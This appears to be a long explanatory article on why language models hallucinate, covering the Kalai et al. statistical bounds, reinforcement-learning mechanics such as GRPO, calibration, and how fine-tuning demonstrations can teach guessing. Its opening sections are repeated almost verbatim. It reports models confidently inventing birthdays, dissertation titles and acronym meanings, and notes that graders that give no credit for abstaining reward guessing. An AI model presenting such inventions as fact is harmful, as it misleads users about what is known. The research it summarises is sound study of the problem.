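# Training language models not to fabricate: how hallucinations arise, how they corrupt learning, and how to penalise them

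## What fabrication is and how a language model is trained

A large language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of text what tends to come next, and writes new text a few letters at a time. Its false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations, or fabrications, and a simple question can produce one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly released model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author and a researcher at OpenAI. They told it to give a day and month only if it knew them. On three attempts in May 2025 it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

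Any one of those replies, seen alone, looks like a looked-up fact, because the format is right and nothing warns the reader. The same researchers asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year, and each named a different university. Models released later in 2025 also answered a similar question wrongly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked them what "PGGB" stands for. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 described an investment fund, and DeepSeek's chatbot gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None asked where the user had seen the letters, as a sensible human assistant probably would have.

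### One word for several kinds of error

A hallucination, or fabrication, is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper for general readers, defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Adding that the model presents the statement as fact excludes wrong answers that are marked as guesses. For example, "Possibly 15 June, but I am guessing" is as wrong about Kalai's birthday as "15-06", but the reader can see that it needs checking.

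A fabrication differs from a lie, because a liar believes one thing and says another in order to deceive. The three birthdays give no sign that the model was hiding a belief. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that no stable belief lies behind any of them. Some researchers therefore prefer the clinical word "confabulation", which *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) explains as false stories that fill gaps in knowledge without intent to deceive. Inconsistent answers are only a clue, though, because a model can also give the same wrong date every time, and that isn't a lie either if the model has no better answer.

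Reasoning errors are harder to separate from fabrication. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and two other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. The question contains all the information needed to answer it, but models read text in chunks of several letters, which makes single letters hard to count. Kalai and colleagues still count this as hallucination, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) also includes reasoning whose steps contradict each other. The difference matters when training a model. "I don't know" is the right reply to the birthday question if the model never learned the date, but a poor reply to the letter question, where the model should work more carefully.

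A model's answer can also contradict a document the user supplied. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news article about a company whose revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations. A model's summary keeps the figure but says the company exceeded expectations. Someone who knows nothing about the company can catch this error by comparing the summary with the article, but there is no such text to check the birthday against.

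The older meaning of "hallucination" is a mismatch with a source. Liu and colleagues trace this meaning to machine translation, where researchers used the word for translations unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers on summarisation then used it for any claim that the source document did not support, even if the claim was true. The word came to cover falsehoods about the world in general only as models became able to answer questions without a source.

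The same answer can be a hallucination under one meaning and correct under the other. Liu and colleagues imagine telling a model that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asking it where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose specifying, for every test, what counts as the truth (a document, a database, the real world) and which source takes priority when two conflict. This seems right to me as a way of documenting tests, though it doesn't settle which standard a given user would want.

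## What fabrication is and how a language model is trained

A large language model is a program that writes text a few letters at a time, using what it has learned from a vast body of existing text about what tends to come next. Its false statements, which researchers call hallucinations or fabrications, read as smoothly as its true ones. A simple question can produce one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly released model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author and a researcher at OpenAI. They told the model to give a day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts in May 2025, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

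Any one of those replies, seen alone, looks like a fact that somebody has looked up, with the right format and no warning to the reader. The same researchers asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year, and each named a different university. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in later models, which were asked that November what "PGGB" stands for. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 described an investment fund, and DeepSeek's chatbot answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the replies included a question about where the user had seen the letters, which a reliable human assistant might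 have asked.

### One word for several kinds of error

A hallucination, or fabrication, is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper for general readers, defines hallucinations in almost the same way, as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The added condition that the model presents the statement as fact excludes guesses that are presented as guesses. "Possibly 15 June, but I am guessing" is just as wrong about Kalai's birthday as "15-06", but the reader knows to check it.

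A fabrication differs from a lie, because a liar believes one thing and says another in order to deceive. The three birthdays give no sign that the model was hiding a belief. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to a repeated question as a sign that no stable belief lies behind any of them. Some researchers prefer the clinical word "confabulation" for this reason. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that it describes false stories that fill gaps in knowledge without intent to deceive. Inconsistent answers are only a clue, though. A model can also give the same wrong date every time without lying, if it has no better answer to give.

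Reasoning errors are harder to separate from fabrication. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the correct answer is 1. Two other chatbots did about as badly, with answers as high as 7. The model had all the information it needed in the question, but models read text in chunks that usually span several letters, which makes single letters hard to count. Kalai and colleagues still count this as hallucination, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) also includes reasoning whose steps contradict each other. The difference matters for training because a model that never learned the date should answer "I don't know" to the birthday question, but should work more carefully on the letter question instead of giving that reply.

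A model's answer can also contradict a document the user supplied. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news article about a company whose revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations. A model summarises the article with the same figure but writes that the company exceeded expectations. Anyone can catch this error by comparing the summary with the article, even if they know nothing about the company, whereas the birthday question comes with no text to check the answer against.

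The older meaning of "hallucination" is a mismatch with a source. Liu and colleagues trace it to machine translation, where researchers applied the term to translations unrelated to the original sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for any claim that the source document did not support, even if the claim was true. As models grew more capable, the word came to cover falsehoods about the world in general.

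The same answer can be a hallucination under one meaning but not the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a prompt that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose that every test should specify what it takes as the truth (a document, a database, the real world) and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

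Claims that nobody can check are also hard to classify. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, count all unverifiable content as hallucination, though they acknowledge that others disagree and that some of it, such as an idea for a research project, is often harmless. Liu and colleagues would mark an unverifiable claim "unknown". The narrow definition requires a false statement, so it also leaves such a claim as unknown.

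A headline such as "hallucinations down 40%" can mean several things. Kim and colleagues audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. In a small survey of 24 of the papers' first authors, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said that their own work had done so. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) argues that evaluations also miss this distinction, because they mostly check whether a response is accurate and so treat a confident error the same as a wrong answer that came with a suitable warning.

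Instead of fabricating, a model can abstain, which means declining to answer because it lacks the knowledge, for example by saying "I don't know". Refusing to help with something dangerous is different, because the model may know the answer. A model that abstained on every question would never fabricate, but it would be useless. Zhang and colleagues list needless "I don't know" replies as a separate fault, under-informativeness.

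### From predicting text to earning rewards

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage can change how often it fabricates.

The first and largest is next-token training, also known as pretraining. A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities assigned to each of its tokens in turn. Training runs through a huge corpus and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.7 when the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 when the probability was 0.01.

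This training produces a base model, which continues text. To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. After "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", a model that never saw the date may still spread its probability over many dates, so three draws can easily give three different ones. The loss rewards matching the corpus and has no separate term for truth. For statistical reasons, false dates would appear even if the corpus contained no errors.

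All training after the base model is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect demonstrations, meaning prompts paired with good responses, and train the model to predict the tokens of those responses. The computation is almost the same as in the first stage, but the new text teaches the model to answer a question where a base model might have continued with three more questions. People write some of the demonstrations, and other models write many. A demonstration can also show the model abstaining, so when developers choose examples, they are also choosing when the model should answer.

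Reinforcement learning, the next stage, works on text that the model writes during training. It runs as a loop:

1. The model receives a question and writes several complete responses, reasoning included. Each one is a rollout.
2. A grader gives every rollout a number, its reward. The grader may be a program that compares the final answer with an answer key, or a second model trained to imitate human preferences.
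3. The training algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the rollout scored than some baseline.
4. The parameters shift so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.

Step 3 needs a baseline. An earlier algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets it by training another model, typically about as large as the first, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which compares the rollouts for one question with each other. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

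Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. Take four rollouts, one of which is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. In the basic version every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. A correct date at the end therefore reinforces everything the model wrote on the way to it, sound or not.

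With this formula, the model learns from differences in reward between its own attempts. If all four rollouts earn the same reward, as when four confident wrong dates all score 0, each reward equals the mean and no rollout is reinforced or discouraged. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) states that such a group contributes nothing to the update, however many of its rollouts were wrong.

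Two restraints keep the updates small. GRPO borrows from PPO a limit, known as clipping, on how much credit one update can gain by changing the probability of a rollout. The other restraint is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The trainer keeps a reference version of the model, usually a copy from the end of supervised fine-tuning, and subtracts a charge from the objective in proportion to the divergence between the model in training and that copy:

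objective = (clipped, advantage-weighted term) − β × KL(current model ‖ reference model)

The KL penalty is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The weight β sets the penalty's strength. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, with 64 rollouts for each question and a pool of about 144,000 mathematics questions. One reason for the penalty is that graders have flaws, and a model that optimises hard against a flawed grader may learn little beyond how to score well with it. However, the penalty favours the reference model's bad habits as well as its good ones, so if the reference model tends to guess, the penalty pushes the trained model towards guessing too.

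### Calibration and coverage

Two more measurements describe how a model handles uncertainty. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers instead of abstaining. Calibration is how closely the probabilities that a model states or implies match how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, whose forecasts are calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain.

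Suppose a model faces 100 questions. For 60 of them, its best answer has a probability of being correct, q, of 0.9. For the other 40, q is 0.2. If the model answers everything, its coverage is 100%, and on average it gets 62 right and 38 wrong. If it abstains on the 40 hard questions, its coverage drops to 60%, and on average it gets 54 right and 6 wrong. Abstaining therefore loses 8 correct answers and avoids 32 wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. An error penalty, the points lost for each wrong answer, expresses that harm as a number.

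Suppose the model answers all 100 questions and states a confidence, c, with each answer. If it reports 90% on the 60 easy questions and 20% on the 40 hard ones, it is calibrated, because 54 of the 60 and 8 of the 40 turn out right. If it reports 90% throughout, it is overconfident, because only 62 of the 100 answers are right. A model that reported 62% on every question would also be calibrated, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to doubt. Besides being calibrated, the stated confidence therefore has to separate the questions the model can answer from the ones it cannot.

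This also applies when a model doesn't state its confidence in words, because its token probabilities imply one, as does how often it repeats an answer. If it gives the same date in seven samples out of ten, the implied probability of that date is roughly 70%. Implied and stated confidence can disagree. DeepSeek-V3 produced three different dates in three attempts, which suggests a low implied confidence in any of them, but it worded each reply as if the date were known.

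Training a model to fabricate less raises two questions. The first is whether a model can learn safely from text that mixes recalled facts with invented ones. Much of the training text now comes from models, including every rollout and many demonstrations, and an invented birthday looks exactly like a recalled one. The second is whether a training signal can penalise confident invention more than admitting ignorance and still produce a useful model. A trainer can score a wrong date below "I don't know", but a model that becomes too cautious will stop answering questions it could have got right.

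## How next-token training produces fabrications

A base model would write false statements even if every sentence in its training corpus were true. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing the task of writing true statements with that of recognising them. Any language model can be used to classify statements as true or false, because it assigns a probability to every text it might write. If it classifies them badly, and its probabilities roughly match the corpus, the rate at which it writes falsehoods is at least about twice its rate of misclassification.

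### Turning a writer into a classifier

The proof divides all the plausible texts a model might write into a set of valid texts, V, and a set of errors, E, which contain |V| and |E| texts respectively. The corpus follows a probability distribution p, which gives errors zero probability. The trained model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to the texts in E.

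Now imagine an examiner who tests the model on a mixture of statements. Half are true statements, which turn up as often as they do in the corpus, and half are false statements picked at random from E. The model counts as calling a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, and as calling it invalid otherwise. (If the model spread all its probability evenly over the false statements, each would get exactly 1/|E|.) Kalai and colleagues write err_iiv, for "is it valid", for the share of wrong verdicts, and prove that

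err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are far more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has one true date and 364 false ones. The term δ is the gap between the model and the corpus in the total probability of all texts above the cut-off, and it measures a weak form of miscalibration.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways a verdict can be wrong. One is that the model rates a false statement above the cut-off. The examiner picks that statement with probability 1/(2|E|), because false statements make up half the test, while the model writes it with probability greater than 1/|E|. The statement therefore adds at least twice as much to the writing error as to the recognition error.

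The other wrong verdicts are on true statements below the cut-off. Suppose these make up 20% of the corpus, and so 10% of the test. If δ is zero, the model also puts 20% of its own probability below the cut-off. There are at most |V| true statements there and none gets more than 1/|E|, so very little of the 20% can go to them and nearly all of it must go to false ones.

Suppose writers mention the birthdays of 100 people equally often, but the training text includes the dates of only 80. The model memorises those 80 and gives each true statement a probability of 0.01. For each of the other 20 people, it spreads 0.01 evenly over 365 dates, or about 0.0000274 per date. This is below the cut-off of 1/36,400, or about 0.0000275, so the model counts as classifying every statement about those 20 people as invalid. Its only classification errors are the 20 true statements it rejects, so err_iiv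 is 0.10. With δ at zero, the theorem implies an error rate of at least 0.197. The model actually generates false statements at a rate of 0.2 × 364/365, or about 0.199.

### Why the loss drives miscalibration towards zero

A model could avoid all errors by answering every question with "I don't know" or by reciting training documents word for word. Kalai and colleagues point out that neither kind of model matches the distribution of text, which is the goal of next-token training. Such an error-free model is consistent with the theorem because its δ is large, but minimising the training loss tends to reduce δ.

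To see why, call the set of texts above the cut-off T. Multiply the model's probability for every text in T by a common factor s, then rescale so that all the probabilities again add up to 1. As a function of s, the average loss is

loss(s) = −p(T) ln s + ln(s × p̂(T) + 1 − p̂(T)) + constant

At s = 1, where the model is unchanged, the slope of this curve is p̂(T) − p(T), whose size is δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment should therefore end up with a small δ.

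In the birthday case, a more cautious model could put 95% of its probability on the 80 memorised dates and only 5% on the other 20 people. It would write falsehoods about 5% of the time, compared with 20% for the model above. But its average loss would be higher, about 5.93 against 5.79, because it gives too little probability to the true statements about the other 20 people that appear in the wider body of text. Minimising next-token loss therefore leads to the first model, even though it fabricates four times as often.

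Real base models seem to be calibrated in related ways. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the probabilities the base model assigned to answers on a multiple-choice test closely match how often those answers were correct. After reinforcement learning, the match is clearly worse. Choosing among four letters is a much narrower task than writing freely, so the chart supports this step of the argument but doesn't prove it.

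Adding "I don't know" to the corpus doesn't avoid the problem the theorem describes, because the theorem's valid texts can already include abstentions. Those abstentions reflect what the writers didn't know, which may differ from what the model doesn't know. For example, an obituary writer gives the date of birth because they know it. A model that imitates obituaries learns to give a date too, whether or not it has ever seen the right one.

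### Facts that follow no pattern

The reduction from writing to recognising is most useful when we know something about how hard recognition is. A model can learn to recognise a misspelt word it has never seen, because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern can help it recognise a stranger's correct birthday. For facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove a bound that depends on counts from the training data.

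Their model of an arbitrary fact is simple. Each question has one correct answer, which chance picked from a set of equally likely candidates, independently of every other question. The training data contain N examples, each of which gives either the correct answer or an abstention. A question is a singleton if exactly one example answers it, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%, any training algorithm then produces a model for which

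err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays it is 364.

Suppose the singleton rate is 0.20 and N is 100 million. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. In the third, 35 + 6 ln N comes to about 145.5, and dividing by 10,000 leaves 0.015. The error rate is therefore at least about 0.18, minus δ. The third term depends strongly on the amount of data:

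| Training examples, N | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | none (the formula gives −0.71) |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.19 |

With 10,000 examples, the lower bound on the error rate is negative, so the proof guarantees nothing. This doesn't mean a model trained on so little data would fabricate less.

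The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of people. If 80 of 100 examples give Einstein's birthday and the other 20 each give the birthday of a different obscure person, the singleton rate is 20%, although 20 of the 21 people are singletons. The model may have memorised all 21 dates. Its errors will come from questions about people it has never read about, and the singleton rate only indicates how many such questions to expect.

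That use of singletons goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953 in a paper on the frequencies of species. Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, 20 of which are the only ones of their species in the collection. If the naturalist takes each butterfly out in turn and checks whether the other 99 include one of the same species, exactly 20 will have no match. A reasonable estimate of the probability that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is therefore 20%. Statisticians call the probability being estimated the missing mass. With 100 million observations, the estimate is within about 0.0006 of the true value with 99% probability, by a guarantee that Kalai and colleagues quote in their proof.

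The rest of the proof uses the fact that an answer missing from the training data cannot have influenced training. The proof can therefore treat each missing birthday as if it were drawn at random after training, when the model's classifications are already fixed. For the people whose birthdays are missing, those classifications are on average no more accurate than coin tosses, so the recognition error is at least about half the missing mass. The reduction doubles this bound to about the missing mass, which is close to the singleton rate.

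Kalai and colleagues also show that a much higher error rate isn't statistically inevitable. They describe an algorithm that memorises every answer in the data. When a question is unseen, it abstains as often as the corpus does on that question and otherwise picks an answer at random. The algorithm is perfectly calibrated, and in the case with 100 million examples its error rate is at most about 0.201. If a real model does much worse on facts of this kind, something besides missing data is causing the extra errors.

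### The earlier theorem, and what it leaves out

The link between singletons and fabrication is older than this proof. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, considered a model that writes without any prompt, and trivial posts about who ate what, where, when and why. A post about a stranger's tuna sandwich last Tuesday is plausible, and if a model made it up, it is almost certainly false. For facts like these they showed that, with at least 99% probability,

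hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

where n is the number of documents. If half of all such posts appear once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. The later theorem adds prompts and abstentions, without which the result would hardly apply to a chatbot.

Kalai and Vempala had to define calibration for whole pieces of information because calibration on single words is too easy to achieve. Trigram models, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated word by word, but they mostly produce gibberish rather than believable false statements.

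Their theorem also gives a reason to expect fewer fabrications about some subjects, such as the titles of articles. Authors advertise their articles, so a title tends to appear on a personal page, in a CV and in several indexes. Few titles should therefore appear only once in the training data, and Kalai and Vempala conclude that nothing in the statistics forces a model to invent references. Models were notorious for inventing them anyway, and one court fined lawyers $5,000 over made-up legal cases. Limited capacity is a likely reason, because the model has to store titles in the same parameters as everything else it has learned. A plain database built from the same corpus would do better.

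A larger corpus would probably still contain singletons, because in many natural collections a steady fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents, which leaves more facts with a single mention.

The bound has weaker empirical support than mathematical support. The 20% in the example is an assumption, since Kalai and colleagues never counted the singleton birthdays in a real corpus. They observe that models rarely make mistakes about national capitals, which appear many times in any large corpus. This fits the theory but doesn't test the number. The closest thing to a direct test is *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by Miao and Kearns, a 2025 preprint published in a journal in 2026, which examines hallucination, singletons and calibration together. Kalai and colleagues write that it "largely corroborates"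 the relationship, which is encouraging, although they are assessing evidence for their own theory.

### Other ways to go wrong

DeepSeek-V3 miscounts the Ds in DEEPSEEK, an error that missing facts can't explain. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a poor model, meaning one that can't represent the task well or hasn't learned to. DeepSeek-V3 represents this task poorly because it reads text in chunks instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason at length before answering, spells the word out letter by letter and counts reliably.

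The trigram model's error can be calculated when it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", with "her mind" and "his mind" as the only options. The model predicts from only the last two words, "out of", which are the same in both sentences. Whatever its parameters, it can't distinguish the two sentences, so it gets at least half of the completions wrong, and training on more text of the same kind wouldn't help.

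Errors in the corpus are another cause, because a base model imitates conspiracy theories and common misconceptions along with everything else. All the bounds above assume a corpus without errors, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher. They add that post-training reduces some of these falsehoods.

Unfamiliar prompts cause errors too. A model asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may instead answer the far more common question of whether feathers or lead is heavier. Kalai and Vempala give the prompt "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true completion. A person would object, but a base model is likely to supply names, because documents in the corpus rarely break off to admit that the writer doesn't know.

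One false statement can lead a model to make others. Muru Zhang and colleagues called this snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). Once a model has falsely written that Kalai took his doctorate at Harvard, the most likely continuation is a Harvard department and a matching year. Kalai and Vempala argue that writing one token at a time does no statistical harm in itself, because any probability distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as a sequence of next-token probabilities. It may still do harm in practice, because a model has limited computation for each token and may write an opening that it can't complete truthfully.

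A model can fabricate even when it has the relevant fact. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, generated biographical paragraphs that fitted two similar scientists equally well, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. They asked models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families to name the right scientist without web access. When the two names were the only options, error rates over 2,925 questions ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. In many of the failures, the model answered correctly when asked about the decisive fact separately.

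The same researchers wrote 500 questions about everyday choices in which an obvious association points to the wrong option. One example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Error rates on the 500 questions were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

Hu and colleagues attribute both results to frequency in the training text. They argue that short distances appear with walking so often that the association outweighs the purpose of the trip. Their mathematical version assumes that, once the prompt has named two candidates, the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the model's preference between them, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The experiments are better evidence, but they show only that models fail to use facts they can state, not that frequency is the reason. All the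 models had also been through post-training, so next-token training may not be the only cause. If the finding holds up, abstention is a poor remedy for this kind of error, because the model already has the information it needs to answer correctly.

The theory gives no comparable reason for a model to contradict a document the user supplied, as in the earlier example of the company whose revenue missed expectations. Kalai and Vempala note that a program that can detect such contradictions by comparing the model's output with the document can also filter them out.

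### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several researchers have concluded from mathematics that language models will always hallucinate. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses computability theory, the study of what programs can and can't do. A simple argument illustrates this type of result. For any program that answers every question, one can define a set of correct answers that differs from the program's answers somewhere, so no single program is right in every possible world. There are also practical limits. If an encryption scheme is sound, no model can read a message without the key in any reasonable time, however much text it has learned from.

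Kalai and colleagues describe a system that anyone could build and that never hallucinates. It uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and replies "I don't know" to anything else, including a request to decrypt a message. Any proof that hallucination is inevitable must therefore exclude this system or count abstention as an error. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which the loss pushes towards calibration. Kalai and Vempala had already warned against reading their own theorem as a proof of inevitability.

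I think this reply refutes the strong claim, but a database with a calculator can do much less than a general assistant. The reply leaves open how much a model must give up to avoid fabrication. Other work addresses this by studying how much a model can say while staying valid.

In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan consider a learner that sees more and more examples from an unknown language, meaning a set of valid strings, but is never told that a string is invalid. Results from the 1960s show that such a learner can't always identify the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still learn to produce new strings that are all valid, as Das and Srivastava (2026) recount in *Innovation*. It may do this by producing strings from only a safe part of the language.

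Suppose the examples so far are 8, 16 and 40, and the language could be the multiples of 2, of 4 or of 8. The learner can safely generate 24 or 32, but 12 is valid only in the first two languages. If it generates only multiples of 8, it may leave out half the language. More examples would eventually identify the language here, but for most collections of possible languages they never do. A learner that generalises beyond the examples must then either produce some invalid strings or miss some valid ones, a failure known as mode collapse. Researchers call this a trade-off between validity and breadth.

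The trade-off doesn't contradict Kalai and colleagues, because a model that abstains gives up breadth, and their database gives up almost all of it. The impossibility result also depends on the learner seeing only valid examples. A learner that also sees invalid strings labelled as invalid can in principle have both breadth and validity. Next-token training doesn't provide these labels, but post-training can whenever a grader marks an answer wrong. However, a grader that gives no credit for "I don't know" also rewards guessing.

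Das and Srivastava work in the setting of the 2023 theorem and define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Hallucination requires innovation, because every training statement is assumed to be true. They prove that innovation also leads to hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. So even if calibration leads to hallucination, a badly calibrated model is unlikely to avoid it while still saying new things.

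Under the setting's assumptions, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and very few are. If a model puts 10% of its probability on unseen birthdays, and each has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, its expected hallucination rate is almost 10%, however it divides that probability among the dates. More data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps generating statements that weren't in its training data.

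The result depends on the assumption about unseen statements, which is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model can correctly state a sum that nobody has written down before. An abstention isn't an innovation if "I don't know" appears in the training data. Das and Srivastava rule out only a model that keeps stating new arbitrary facts and getting them right.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model that doesn't err must be badly calibrated. In their theorem, a calibrated model writes each kind of text about as often as the corpus does. A model that writes "I don't know" where an obituary would give a date is miscalibrated in that sense. Yet the confidence it reports with its answers, which matters more to a user, could still be calibrated.

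Of the 100 birthdays, the ideal model would give the 80 it has memorised and abstain on the other 20. No theorem rules this out, but the model would have to tell the two groups apart, and the proofs don't establish whether it can do so after next-token training.

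## Finding out what the model knows and choosing demonstrations to match

A developer could train a model to give the 80 birthdays it has memorised and abstain on the other 20 by writing 80 demonstrations with dates and 20 that say "I don't know". The hard part is finding out which birthdays the model has memorised. A developer who skips that step and just collects correct answers will include many that the model can't recall. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk at Berkeley that imitating such answers teaches a model to guess.

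### How correct answers can teach guessing

In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Yoav Goldberg (2023) explains how a correct demonstration can teach a model to fabricate. Suppose a demonstration pairs a question about someone's birthday with the right date. If the model has stored the date, training strengthens the habit of answering from memory. If it hasn't, training still raises the probability of that date. The model may memorise the pair, which helps with no other question, or it may learn to answer any birthday question with a plausible date, and so give false dates when users ask about other people.

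Demonstrations of abstaining can cause the opposite problem. If the model knows the date but the demonstrated answer is "I don't know", training teaches it to withhold what it knows. Goldberg expected both problems when developers train an open base model on a chatbot's replies, because the two models know different facts. The base model learns to invent answers where the chatbot knew more, and to abstain where the chatbot knew less.

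The argument applies only to questions the model must answer from memory. A summary can take its facts from the supplied document, and a short story doesn't need to be true. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman also distinguished wrong guesses from "pattern completion", in which a model fails to express its uncertainty, accepts a false premise or continues an earlier mistake.

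Goldberg concluded that truthful answering requires reinforcement learning, where a grader can mark the model's own fabrications wrong. He reasoned that people can't tell which facts a model has learned, so they can't write demonstrations to match. One commenter on his post objected that training which updates all the parameters might teach the new fact, as pretraining does. Another pointed to results from OpenAI's InstructGPT models, where supervised fine-tuning appeared to reduce hallucination compared with the base model. Settling the question required experiments that could distinguish facts a model had already learned from those it hadn't.

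### Estimating what a model knows

The most direct method is to ask a question many times and compare the replies with an answer key. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, put each question to the model after ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set they took one greedy answer, which uses the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers with some randomness. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

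- HighlyKnown: the greedy answer is right with all ten sets (24% of questions).
- MaybeKnown: the greedy answer is right with some sets but not all (23%).
- WeaklyKnown: the greedy answer is never right, but at least one random sample is (17%).
- Unknown: no answer is right (36%).

This takes 170 runs per question, and more than 15 million for the whole dataset. It also needs an answer key, and exact matching rejects some good answers. When the researchers checked 100 rejected answers by hand, 90 were wrong, and the rest were paraphrases of the key or differed from it in how specific they were.

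Lucky guesses can also make a model seem to know a fact it doesn't. A model that spread its guesses evenly over 365 dates would have about a 36% chance of hitting the right birthday at least once in 160 random samples, and the question would then count as WeaklyKnown. A model may also store a fact that it fails to recall when asked, so sampling measures only what a model can produce under particular prompts.

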